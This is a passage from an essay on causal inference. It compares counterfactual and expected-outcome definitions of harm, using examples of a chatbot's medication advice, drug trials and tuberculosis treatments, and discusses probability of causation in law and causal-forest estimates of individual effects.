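Other definitions also need some kind of baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate for one action relative to another, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of wellbeing, and acknowledges that anyone who applies the definition has to justify their choice of level.

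We can't avoid the choice by comparing every pair of options and picking the overall winner, because there may not be one. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made the patient ill. These are the results, with the outcomes in order from worst to best:

| | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
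|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1/6 | | |
| Extensively drug-resistant infection | | 1/2 | |
| Multidrug-resistant infection | | | 5/6 |
| Latent infection | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment. The example counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse, so a slightly worse infection counts the same as a death. Richens and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of the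 loss.

We also can't always use what would really have happened as the comparison. Suppose Ana would otherwise have asked a rival chatbot, which would have given her the same dangerous advice. Compared with what would really have happened, this chatbot did her no harm, and the same would be true of the rival if she had asked it instead. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In the usual version, a thief steals from someone whom a second thief was about to rob. Richens and colleagues answer that we should ignore the first theft's effect on the second thief and compare the theft with a world in which neither thief robs the victim.

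But Richens and colleagues don't think we should always ignore such effects. If someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they count the torture as what would otherwise have happened and conclude that the shot didn't harm him. Yet they conclude that a thief who steals $1, and thereby stops another thief from stealing $2, does harm the victim, even though the two cases have the same causal structure. They infer that there are different kinds of harm and that we have to say which one we mean. Developers who report a probability of harm would therefore have to say what alternative they assumed and which of its consequences they counted, and a user could reject those choices without disputing the data.

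## The view that harm should be judged by expected outcomes

Dawid and Senn would stop asking how a person would have fared otherwise, and ask which action works better among people with the same known features. On this view, an action causes expected-outcome harm if its average result among those people is worse than the alternative's. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this interventionist harm. If *u* is the utility of an outcome and *l* stands for the known features, the condition is

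mean of *u*(Y(1)) among people with *l* < mean of *u*(Y(0)) among people with *l*

Suppose again that 5% of users over 65 have an adverse event with the chatbot's advice and 4% have one without it. If nothing else matters to them, the advice causes expected-outcome harm to every user over 65 who follows it, including the 95% who have no event. The definition depends only on what we could expect beforehand, so what happens to a user later doesn't change whether the advice counts as harming them.

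A randomised trial can establish this kind of harm, because the definition compares only the two averages that such a trial estimates. The definition doesn't depend on how often each pair of outcomes occurs in the same person.

The people in a trial may still differ from the person who has to decide. Dawid and Senn think this matters less than it seems, because only the direction of the effect has to carry over, not its size. Drug companies often make a similar assumption when they compare two formulations of a drug by testing both on healthy young volunteers and apply the results to frail elderly patients. They don't expect the two groups to absorb the same amount of the drug, but they assume the ratio between the formulations will be about the same.

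Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this definition fits medical ethics better than the counterfactual one. If trials find two drugs equally good, a doctor who prescribes either has taken due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. So "first, do no harm" can't simply mean that no patient may end up worse off than they would have been with another treatment.

### The most recoveries

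Dawid and Senn's main argument is that judging by expected outcomes saves the most people. Suppose *N* patients have the same known features, a share *p* of them would recover with a treatment, and a share *q* would recover without it. If a doctor treats a fraction *t* of them, the expected number of recoveries is

*N* × (*tp* + (1 − *t*)*q*) = *N* × (*q* + *t*(*p* − *q*))

If *p* is greater than *q*, this number rises with *t*, so the doctor should treat everyone. If *p* is less than *q*, the doctor should treat no one. Treating only the patients who would benefit would be better, but the doctor doesn't know enough to identify them. The same reasoning applies separately to each group of patients who share a set of features. If doses are scarce, the doctor should give them first to the patients with the largest *p* − *q*, the conditional average effect.

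Any rule that uses the same information and decides differently will therefore produce fewer recoveries on average. Mueller and Pearl's drug example shows how large the loss can be. By their analysis, of every 1,000 men, the drug would save 490 and kill 210 who would otherwise have lived, while the remaining 300 would die either way.

Dawid and Senn imagine a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that killing one man is as bad as failing to save three. The drug would save 490 men and kill 210, so treating everyone scores 490 − 3 × 210 = −140. The doctor therefore withholds the drug, and 280 more men die. The doctor would have treated everyone if the weight on killing had been below 490/210, or about 2.3.

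| Policy for 1,000 men | Survive | Killed by the drug | Die, but the drug would have saved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 490 | 210 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 210 | 0 | 490 |
| Treat the 700 who want the drug | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The argument also applies to a single patient. A man who knows nothing else about himself has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. The cautious doctor refuses him the drug out of concern for his safety, although the man has good reason to want it.

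### Whether this approach misses some harms

The best policy in the table treats only the men who want the drug, and we need the survey of men's own choices to discover it. Mueller and Pearl also had to add the survey to the trial to tell that the drug kills some men. They take such cases to support counterfactual reasoning, and in a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article they called a "counterfactual approach" "vital for effective decision-making policies". They distinguish decisions about a specific individual from decisions about a group that resembles the individual, and hold that the first kind is better informed.

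Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that this comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use the survey in only one of the two analyses. If both analyses use it, each man's preference about the drug counts as one of his known features. Among men who don't want the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it, so giving it to them causes expected-outcome harm. Among men who want it, 70% survive with it and none survive without it. These averages are enough to identify the best policy, without considering together what would happen to the same man with and without the drug.

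They also prove that the two analyses always detect harm in the same cases if the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. This is because the lower limit on counterfactual harm is above zero only if some identifiable group does worse on average with the action, and in that case the action also causes expected-outcome harm.

This answers the objection that the expected-outcome approach overlooks harms that the data could reveal, but the two approaches can still lead to different decisions. Suppose a man arrives unconscious, and nobody knows whether he would want the drug. Under both approaches, the data can show that the drug kills some men. Dawid and Senn would still give it to him, because it raises his chance of survival from 21% to 49%, while the cautious doctor would withhold it. Sarvet and Stensrud claim only that the two approaches will lead to equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial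 settings", and giving harms extra weight is controversial.

Mueller and Pearl's figures also describe groups rather than a specific individual. Their 21% is the share of men the drug would kill, and it applies to the unconscious man only because he is a man.

### Whether killing is worse than failing to save

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) develops a method for people who do want to give harms extra weight. It opens with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Anyone who thinks the driver shouldn't turn the trolley believes that something besides the number of deaths matters. A doctor might likewise think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. An ordinary utility function can't express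 this, because it gives the same score to every treated patient who dies, whether the drug killed them or failed to help.

Let saving a patient count as 1 and killing one count as −*w*. If the treatment has no other costs, its average value per patient is

P(benefit) − *w* × P(harm) = (*p* − *q*) − (*w* − 1) × P(harm)

The two sides are equal because P(benefit) is *p* − *q* plus P(harm). If *w* is 1, the last term is zero and the rule is the same as choosing by expected outcomes. If *w* is larger, the decision also depends on the probability of harm, which the trial alone can only place between 0% and 21% for the men. If *w* is 3, the value of treating them could be anything from +0.28 to −0.14, so the doctor can't tell whether to treat.

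Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some other policy. Relative to treating no one, treating the men could lose up to 0.14, so the doctor shouldn't treat them. But if the comparison is with treating everyone, withholding the drug from the men could lose up to 0.28, so the doctor should treat them. When they applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommendations varied substantially with the weight and the comparison policy. Sarvet and Stensrud count this as a disadvantage, because someone who judges by expected outcomes doesn't have to choose a comparison policy.

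They also question giving harms more weight than benefits. Withholding a drug from a man it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a man it would save. To value these differently, we have to treat giving the drug as an action and withholding it as merely not acting. That distinction is unclear when the drug is already standard care. Stopping it would then kill 490 men and save 210, which no doctor who gives harms extra weight could accept. So if harms have a weight of 3, a hospital that already uses the drug should keep using it and a hospital that doesn't should never start, even though their patients are the same.

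Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, apply such weights to a case where the result is absurd. You have to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills one time in six, but you may switch to one that kills one time in seven. If the guns' results are independent, then on average, out of 42 games, only the first gun would kill you in 6, only the second in 5, both in 1, and neither in 30. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a death prevented by it, the score for switching is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, which favors keeping the deadlier gun.

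Gelman and Mikhaeil would first calculate your chance of survival with each gun and then apply the weights. Switching raises your chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so there is no loss to count double. They think the original weighting could make sense for two snakebite antidotes that fail as often as the guns kill, each in people with a different genetic condition. Switching antidotes would then kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. Even so, a patient who doesn't know their genes has a better chance with the new antidote.

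In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Koch, Imai and Strzalecki object that the weights can be applied to probabilities in more than one way, and that another way still favours the deadlier gun. But they defend unequal weights for some decisions. In their example, one in six suspects will be rearrested before trial if a judge releases them, and one in seven if the judge demands cash bail. If each suspect's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of suspects but causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm might release the suspects.

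That decision seems reasonable, but the judge doesn't need counterfactuals to reach it. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it, including people whose behaviour it doesn't change, and an ordinary utility function can subtract a fixed amount for that burden.

Koch and colleagues show that giving harms extra weight is consistent. Their proof applies the standard axioms of rational choice to preferences about everything that could have happened to a person, not just what did happen. So the cautious doctor isn't contradicting himself. But Dawid and Senn show that his principle leads to 280 more deaths per 1,000 men, which he has to defend on moral grounds. Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody could ever check how the men benefited from his caution, because no patient will learn whether the drug would have killed him.

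### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Counting harms and benefits equally doesn't solve every problem. In Sawant and Stensrud's hypothetical tuberculosis example, a hospital that follows the majority can switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment, with each switch better for at least half of patients.

Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, an outcome better than any they could have untreated. The other half develop an extensively drug-resistant infection, which is worse than any possible result of weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics are better than no treatment only for patients who would die untreated (one in six) or whom weak antibiotics would cure (one in six), so at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

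Knowing every patient's potential outcomes wouldn't help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for exactly two-thirds of these patients, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for two-thirds, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for two-thirds.

Expected utility can't produce such a circle, because it gives each treatment a single number. Sawant and Stensrud first give the six outcomes utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, where 1 is death and 6 is a cure without side effects. They then try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order but space them differently. The second scale is 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and the third is 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

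| Treatment | Results | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively drug-resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

On the first scale all three treatments tie, so none causes expected-outcome harm compared with another. But on that scale the step from death to a resistant infection is no bigger than the step from a cure with side effects to a cure without them, and few patients would agree. Strong antibiotics are the best treatment on the second scale and the worst on the third. Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three. So although expected utility guarantees a consistent ranking, two doctors who disagree about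 how bad a resistant infection is can still disagree about which treatment is harmful.

The circle also depends on comparing the treatments in pairs. Koch and colleagues reply that a hospital with three options should make one choice among all three, using a single score that accounts for every patient's three potential outcomes. The hospital could, for instance, score each treatment by the number of patients for whom it is best. In Sawant and Stensrud's population, the three treatments tie, because each is best for one-third of patients.

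This avoids the circle, but Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of two options can then depend on which other options exist. If weak antibiotics weren't available, strong antibiotics would no longer tie with no treatment, because they would be the better option for two-thirds of patients. A ranking by expected utility doesn't change in this way.

Giving harms extra weight would stop the hospital from cycling through these treatments, but only by preventing it from switching at all. If the hospital required more than five patients to gain for each one who lost, it would keep whichever treatment it started with.

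The example counts against only some uses of counterfactuals. If there are only two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, choosing whichever treatment helps more people than it harms is the same as choosing by expected outcomes, so the preferences can't form a circle. The two methods also agree if we measure the size of each gain and loss and weight gains and losses equally.

### What we can no longer say about one person

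Someone who judges only by expected outcomes cannot claim that an action harmed a particular person. If older users have the same event rate with and without the chatbot's advice, the advice does no harm by this standard, even if it caused a bleed in 20 of them and prevented one in 20 others. If one of the first 20 asks whether the advice caused her bleed, the standard cannot be used to answer her.

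In American malpractice cases, courts do ask what would have happened otherwise, and a provider may be liable if a patient would have escaped injury "but for" the provider's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that we could explain these rulings without counterfactuals by reading them as holding a provider liable only if the treatment was certain to injure patients like this one and none of them would have been injured without it. A clinical trial could establish both facts. But on this reading, a doctor whose treatment raised a patient's risk of death from 0% to 90% would not be liable.

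The approach also requires us to decide which features count. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 chatbot users have an adverse event with the advice and 120 would have one without it, but among the 400 users over 65, 20 have one with the advice and 16 would without it. Judged by expected outcomes, the advice harms the users over 65 but not users as a whole. Sarvet and Stensrud define a person's relevant features as the largest set of measured characteristics for which we know whether people who share them do better or worse on average with the action. A developer who never records anyone's age could therefore report, correctly by this definition, that the advice harms nobody. Dawid and Senn's argument still gives the developer a reason to find out users' ages, since withholding the advice from those over 65 would reduce the number of adverse events from 100 to 96.

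More measurement may not settle whether the advice harms Ana. Suppose trials show that the advice makes things worse on average for people over 65 and better for people who ask a pharmacist, but no trial has included enough people who belong to both groups. Each set of relevant features then contains only one feature, so neither set is the largest. The advice harms Ana if we go by her age and helps her if we go by her visit to the pharmacist, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

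## Whether there is a fact about what would have happened to one person

Suppose Ana follows the advice and has a bleed. The advice harmed her in the counterfactual sense only if she would have been better off ignoring it, and Dawid doubts that there is usually a fact about whether she would have been.

If the state of Ana's body and surroundings completely determines what happens under each option, she has two fixed potential outcomes, and it is either true or false that she would have bled anyway. If bleeding is partly a matter of chance, she might or might not have bled without the advice, and it is hard to see what would make either answer true.

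### Fixed outcomes and the objection to them

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, defends fixed outcomes using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that each calculate one variable from its causes. With one action and one outcome, the equation is *y* = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* is whether Ana follows the advice, *y* is whether she has an event, and *u* is everything else that could affect the result. Once we fix *u*, exactly one of four things is true: she has an event either way, in neither case, only with the advice, or only without it. On this view, we need probabilities only because we don't know *u*.

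Dawid objects that nobody can check an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. He also finds fixed outcomes fatalistic, because they imply that each patient's response to a drug is settled before the patient takes it. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez write that such determinism is "out of favour as a general scientific or philosophical principle" (quoted in Beckers 2025, *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*). Dawid says in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that he doesn't regard the future as determined, particularly when his own actions may affect it.

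Pearl admits that fixed responses look "horridly fatalistic" if *u* is just a person's identity, but he thinks they look natural if *u* includes every biological and psychological factor that affects the response, before and after treatment. He adds that ordinary science is full of claims about what would have happened. We can use Ohm's law to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a current nobody tried, and we can still test the law.

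Dawid distinguishes two questions about aspirin: "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" and "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl argues that even the question about the past is testable. We could follow people through many headaches and see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin are more likely than average to benefit from it next time.

Such a test can distinguish two cases that an ordinary trial can't. Suppose aspirin clears half of all headaches, and none clear without it. It might always work for half of people and never for the rest, or it might work half of the time for everyone. After one success, the chance of another is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. But this only shows how people differ from one another over time. If someone's headaches sometimes clear by chance without aspirin, repetition can show how often, but not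 whether Tuesday's headache would have cleared without it. The test is also impossible for a harm that can't be repeated, such as a fatal bleed.

Beckers proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we can't assume determinism everywhere, and with Pearl that statements about what would have happened can still have a meaning. One of his examples is a cue ball that hits two other balls. If we say only that there was a collision, we can't predict which balls will go into the pockets, even if the cue ball's exact momentum determines this. Pearl would treat the missing detail as a hidden variable. Beckers proves that for some coarse descriptions, no real hidden variable could supply the missing detail, because it would have to divide a state of the world that is already as specific as possible.

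A determinist could answer that the complete physical state still settles what happens, however we describe it. Beckers replies that we have never decided how terms such as "civil war" or "being grateful" correspond to microscopic states. The same seems true of "Ana ignores the advice". She could ignore it by taking her old dose at eight or at nine, with food or without, and she might bleed in some of these cases but not in others. So even in a deterministic world, there may be no single outcome she would have had. I think this is a bigger problem in Ana's case than whether physics is deterministic.

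### A chatbot that could have answered differently

Chance can also enter through the AI system. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users who type exactly the same question can therefore get different advice.

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) asks what a model would have said in reply to a different question. He answers that we can ask the model that question now, and any reply it gives is one it might have given then. If we ask several times and get different replies, none of them is the one reply it would have given.

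However, computers normally produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure, so a developer who saved the starting number could recover a single answer. Beckers considers this an implementation detail, since the designers intend the model to pick at random. Other researchers, including Chatzi and colleagues, link the random choices in the two cases so that the hypothetical answer usually stays close to the real one. Beckers thinks this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models efficiently. It doesn't help find small changes to a question that would have led to a very different answer, because it makes such changes look rarer.

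The randomness also means that harm from using a chatbot can differ from harm from the answer it gave. Suppose many users over 65 ask the same question about their medication:

| | Share of users | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Get a dangerous answer | 10% | 23% |
| Get a sound answer | 90% | 3% |
| All who ask the chatbot | 100% | 5% |
| Same people without the chatbot | | 4% |

Before Ana asks her question, her risk is one percentage point higher if she plans to use the chatbot than if she doesn't. Once she has an answer, following it either raises her risk by 19 points or lowers it by one, depending on the answer. Even someone who judges harm by expected outcomes therefore has to say whether "the system" means the chatbot or the particular answer she got.

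### Chance that remains after every cause is fixed

Watson and Beckers study nondeterministic causal models, in which an outcome can remain random even after we fix all of its causes, including hidden ones. In such a model, Ana has two probabilities of an event, one with the advice and one without it, instead of two fixed outcomes.

To work out how likely it is that the advice harmed her, we need to know how her outcome with the advice is related to her outcome without it. Beckers argues that once we have fixed all the causes, the two outcomes are independent, so the one we didn't observe keeps the probability it had beforehand. In 2000, Dawid suggested treating the outcomes as independent in this way, and the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland did so in a reply to him. Beckers proves that his account is equivalent to the one in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian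 Networks* (2024).

Take the treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% who recover without it. If there are no hidden causes, each patient has exactly these two chances, and we can multiply them:

P(benefit) = 0.49 × 0.79 = 0.387

P(harm) = 0.51 × 0.21 = 0.107

The trial alone gave only ranges, but we now have exact figures. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024) presents such figures as a possible compromise between Mueller and Pearl, who want to use the probabilities of benefit and harm, and Dawid and Senn, who object that data can't determine them.

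But the assumption is very strong, because it means we have recorded every difference in frailty between patients that affects recovery. If we allow hidden causes, the range for harm goes back to 0% to 21%. Watson and Beckers use the term "inheritance" for the general result that, without further assumptions, nondeterministic models have the same limits as deterministic ones.

Data with one outcome per patient can't tell us whether Pearl or Dawid is right about determinism. We can replace a patient whose outcomes are random with a mixture of imaginary patients whose outcomes are fixed, in the right proportions, without changing any rate we could observe or the share harmed. Conversely, a fixed outcome is a random one with a probability of 0% or 100%.

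Nondeterministic models allow assumptions that make no sense in a deterministic one, such as that hidden causes never make recovery certain or impossible. Suppose every patient's chance of recovery is between 10% and 90%, with or without the treatment. By Watson and Beckers' formula, the treatment then harms between 6.2% and 15% of patients. The lower limit is above zero because even a patient with a 90% chance of recovery sometimes does not recover.

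They tested this kind of assumption on a model of education and income fitted to real data, in which age was a hidden cause of both. When they used the true limits on the probabilities, their ranges were about 80% narrower. In a model based on a trial of a job-search programme, they instead limited how much a hidden cause could affect who received the programme, and the ranges shrank by about 40%. In both tests they knew the right limits because they had built the models. Someone who guessed limits that were too strict could get a narrow range that excludes the true value, and could detect only some of these mistakes from the data.

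### Deciding whether to treat

Watson and Beckers apply their results to a doctor who, like Dawid and Senn's cautious doctor, will treat only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. In the trial, the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm by 28 percentage points, so the doctor will treat only if the probability of harm is below 14%.

They add an invented survey of patients who choose for themselves whether to take the treatment. Of all the patients, 28% choose the treatment and recover, 42% choose it and don't recover, 14% avoid it and recover, and 16% avoid it and don't recover.

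| What the doctor relies on | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% to 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0% to 16% | Undecided |
| Both, and treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0% to 11.5% | Treat |
| Both, and treatment never harms anyone | 0% | Treat |

The doctor only needs to know that the probability of harm is below 14%. Watson and Beckers point out that Dawid and Senn's own survey already shows it is at most 12%. This doctor would therefore know enough to treat, even though the exact probability remains unknown.

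The assumption in the third row is weaker than the one in the last row, because a patient whose chances improve can still be unlucky. The weaker assumption is also partly testable. If it holds, the recovery rate among people who choose freely must lie between the trial's rates with and without treatment. In the invented survey that rate is 42%, between 21% and 49%. The assumption fails for Mueller and Pearl's men, 70% of whom survive when they choose freely. A rate in the required range doesn't prove the assumption, because the treatment could lower some patients' chances and raise others'.

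I also doubt that a doctor who accepts the assumption has reason to be so cautious. If the treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery, any remaining harm is bad luck. Yet a doctor who weighted harm by four instead of three would still be undecided.

The difficulty is clearest with a useless pill. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of recovery with or without it, and whether a patient would recover with the pill is independent of whether they would recover without it. The pill then "harms" the 25% of patients (0.5 × 0.5) who would recover only without it and benefits the 25% who would recover only with it, although it changes no one's chances. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that almost every treatment causes some harm in this sense, and say that doctors should therefore give harm less extra weight than they would in a deterministic model.

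Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal, to calculate each person's chances before applying the weights, handles the pill better. The pill then harms nobody.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't think the choice of method depends on whether the world is deterministic. In one of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, and could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by seven. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat it as random, because the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers.

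Koch and colleagues object that if we calculate the chances first, we lose the special concern about harm. They show that, under mild conditions, some rule that considers each option's outcomes separately would lead to the same recommendations. They also prove that giving harm extra weight is consistent, whether outcomes are fixed or random. But consistency does not rule out refusing to switch from one useless pill to another.

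### Whether the system caused an injury

After an injury, people want to know whether the system caused it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of Anders, who develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a vaccination. We can't tell from expected outcomes whether the vaccine caused his illness. Dawid says in the published conversation, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

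The probability of necessity is the chance that a person who was exposed and suffered the outcome would have escaped it without the exposure. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 1.5% of people are injured with an AI system and 1% without it. If 10,000 people use the system, we expect 150 injuries, compared with 100 if none of them had used it. These are four ways that could happen:

| What lies behind the 150 injuries | Would have happened anyway | Probability of necessity |
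|---|---|---|
| 100 people are injured either way | 100 | 33% |
| 200 frail people each have a 75% risk with the system and 50% without | 75 | 50% |
| Everyone has a 1.5% risk with the system and 1% without | 1.5 | 99% |
| The system injures 150 people who would have been safe and protects 100 others | 0 | 100% |

The second and third rows treat each person's two outcomes as independent, given their risks. We can't tell any of these cases apart using the trial data, so we can conclude only that the probability of necessity is between 1/3 and 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) stresses that even the best possible data on the effects of an exposure leave a range like this.

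The nondeterministic model without hidden causes gives a 99% probability that an injured person would have escaped injury without the system. Only 1% of people are injured without it, and the model assumes that the injured person was no more likely than anyone else to be one of them. For a frail person with a 50% risk of injury without the system, the probability would be 50%, even though chance still plays a part.

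The 99% doesn't depend on how dangerous the system is. If the injury rate with the system were also 1%, so that it made no difference to anyone's risk, the probability of necessity in this model would still be 99%. The same is true if the system cut the injury rate in half. Injuries are rare, so someone who goes through the same day again with fresh luck will almost always be fine. Even with the system, she would escape injury 98.5% of the time. I therefore don't think the 99% is good evidence that the system was to blame.

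### More likely than not

In civil cases, the injured person usually has to show that it is more likely than not that they would have escaped the injury "but for" the defendant's conduct. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) reports a common claim that a relative risk above 2 is enough. The relative risk is the injury rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it, which is 1.5 in the example above. The lowest possible probability of necessity is

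1 − 1 / relative risk

provided this is above zero. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower limit is above one half, and the injured person seems to have met the standard.

A court can't tell from a relative risk below 2 alone whether causation is more likely than not. With a relative risk of 1.5, the lower limit on the probability of causation is 1/3, but the true probability could be well above one half. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, makes this point. Even a relative risk above 2 is enough to show that causation is more likely than not only if the evidence applies to the person in question and nothing else about the case suggests otherwise.

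The lower limit is the share of injuries beyond the number expected without the exposure, here 50 out of 150. Greenland and Robins have objected since the 1980s to treating this share as the probability of causation itself. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes doing so as a common fallacy.

One reason the two can differ is that an exposure may bring forward an injury that would have happened later. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count that as causation too. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example of two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other exposed person and her twin both survive. By the end, one of the two people in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1, even though the exposure hastened the only death among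 the exposed.

The same could be true of the 150 injuries. The system may have caused 50 that would otherwise never have happened and brought forward the other 100 by several months. It would then have contributed to all 150, but a court relying on the doubling rule would reject every claim.

The nondeterministic model without hidden causes leads to the opposite mistake, because it makes causation more likely than not whenever an injury is rare. A court could avoid the worst of these mistakes by first asking whether the exposure can cause the injury at all. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* proposes this order for workers' compensation, with experts asking whether an exposure caused one worker's illness only if good studies show that it can cause the disease.

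If Ana sues the chatbot's developer, her chat history could matter more than the overall injury rate. In the example with dangerous and sound answers, 5% of users over 65 have an adverse event, and 4% would have one without the chatbot. The relative risk is 1.25, so the lower limit on the probability that the chatbot caused her injury is 20%. If her history shows that she got the dangerous answer, the rates are 23% and 4%, and the lower limit rises to 83%. If it shows that she got the sound answer, the rates are 3% and 4%, and the lower limit is zero.

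Because the software picks answers at random, users who ask the same question are in effect in a randomised trial of those answers. The developer therefore couldn't blame the difference between 23% and 3% on frailer people tending to get worse advice. But the 83% is a limit for a group of users, and it could be wrong for Ana if she was much more likely than the others to bleed without the chatbot.

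## What treatment-effect estimates can say about one person

Ana could differ greatly from the users behind that 83%. To account for such differences, the developer could estimate how the effect of the advice varies with age, medication and whatever else it knows about users. The results look personal because each user gets a number calculated from their own characteristics.

### Estimating effects that vary

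The simplest method adds an interaction term to a regression, which is an equation that predicts an outcome from several variables. Suppose a large randomised trial among users over 65 finds these rates of adverse events:

| Users over 65 | With advice | Without advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a blood thinner (25%) | 14% | 10% | +4 points |
| Don't take one (75%) | 2% | 2% | 0 |

If each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the regression is

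event rate = 2% + 8% × blood thinner + 0% × advice + 4% × blood thinner × advice

The coefficient on the last term, the interaction, is the difference between the two groups' effects, which here is four percentage points. The average effect is one point because only a quarter of these users take the drug.

With interaction terms, researchers have to decide which characteristics to compare. A causal forest, a method that Stefan Wager and Susan Athey published in 2018, searches for them. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), which applies it to treatments for depression, describes the main steps. The computer draws a random sample of the trial's participants and divides it in two. Using the first half, it tries many ways of splitting people by one characteristic, such as being over 75 or taking a blood thinner, and keeps the split with the largest difference in treatment effect between the two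 sides. It then splits each side again in the same way, and stops when the groups get small. The result is a tree whose leaves are the final groups.

Next, the computer sorts the second half of the sample into the leaves. In each leaf, it subtracts the event rate without the advice from the event rate with it. Wager and Athey call this use of separate data "honesty". If the computer used the same people to choose the splits and to estimate the differences, the estimates would be too large, because it would have chosen splits that happened to show large differences in those people.

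A single tree depends heavily on who was in the sample, so the computer grows many trees from different samples. To estimate the effect for one person, it finds their leaf in every tree and averages the results. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) used causal forests in a randomised trial of about 23,500 people claiming unemployment benefits. The researchers predicted the effect on each participant using only trees that had not learned from that participant's data.

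*Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes a causal forest as learning which people count as someone's neighbours, then comparing the treated neighbours with the untreated ones. So the forest chooses a kind of reference class for each person. Only three users over 65 asked a pharmacist, too few for a leaf of their own. Some trees would group Ana with other older users and others with people who asked a pharmacist, and the forest would average the trees' estimates.

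A causal forest estimates only conditional average effects, so even a perfect estimate can hide opposite effects on individuals. The estimated effect is zero for users who don't take a blood thinner, but the advice could be causing an event in 2% of them and preventing one in another 2%. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, Kallus showed in earlier work that if we know only the conditional average effects, there is no limit to how bad the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people could be.

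*The As-If Machine* (2026), a randomised study of whether personalised AI counterfactuals make policy risks feel closer, plots its causal-forest estimates with shaded bands. The bands show how uncertain the average effect is for people with given characteristics, and the paper warns that they are "not confidence intervals for individual treatment effects". An interval for one person's effect would need a different method, with its own guarantee of how often the interval contains the true value.

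### When two effect models disagree

Two effect models can give the same person different estimates, just as two risk models can. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) proposes settling this with Roth and colleagues' reconciliation procedure. Suppose two models disagree about 20% of users, for whom the first estimates that the advice raises the risk by three percentage points and the second estimates no effect. In new randomised data, 5% of such users have an event with the advice and 4% without it, so the average effect is one point. The first model has the larger error, so we lower its estimates for this group by two points. As with risks, each correction makes a model more accurate, and the process ends when the models agree about nearly everyone.

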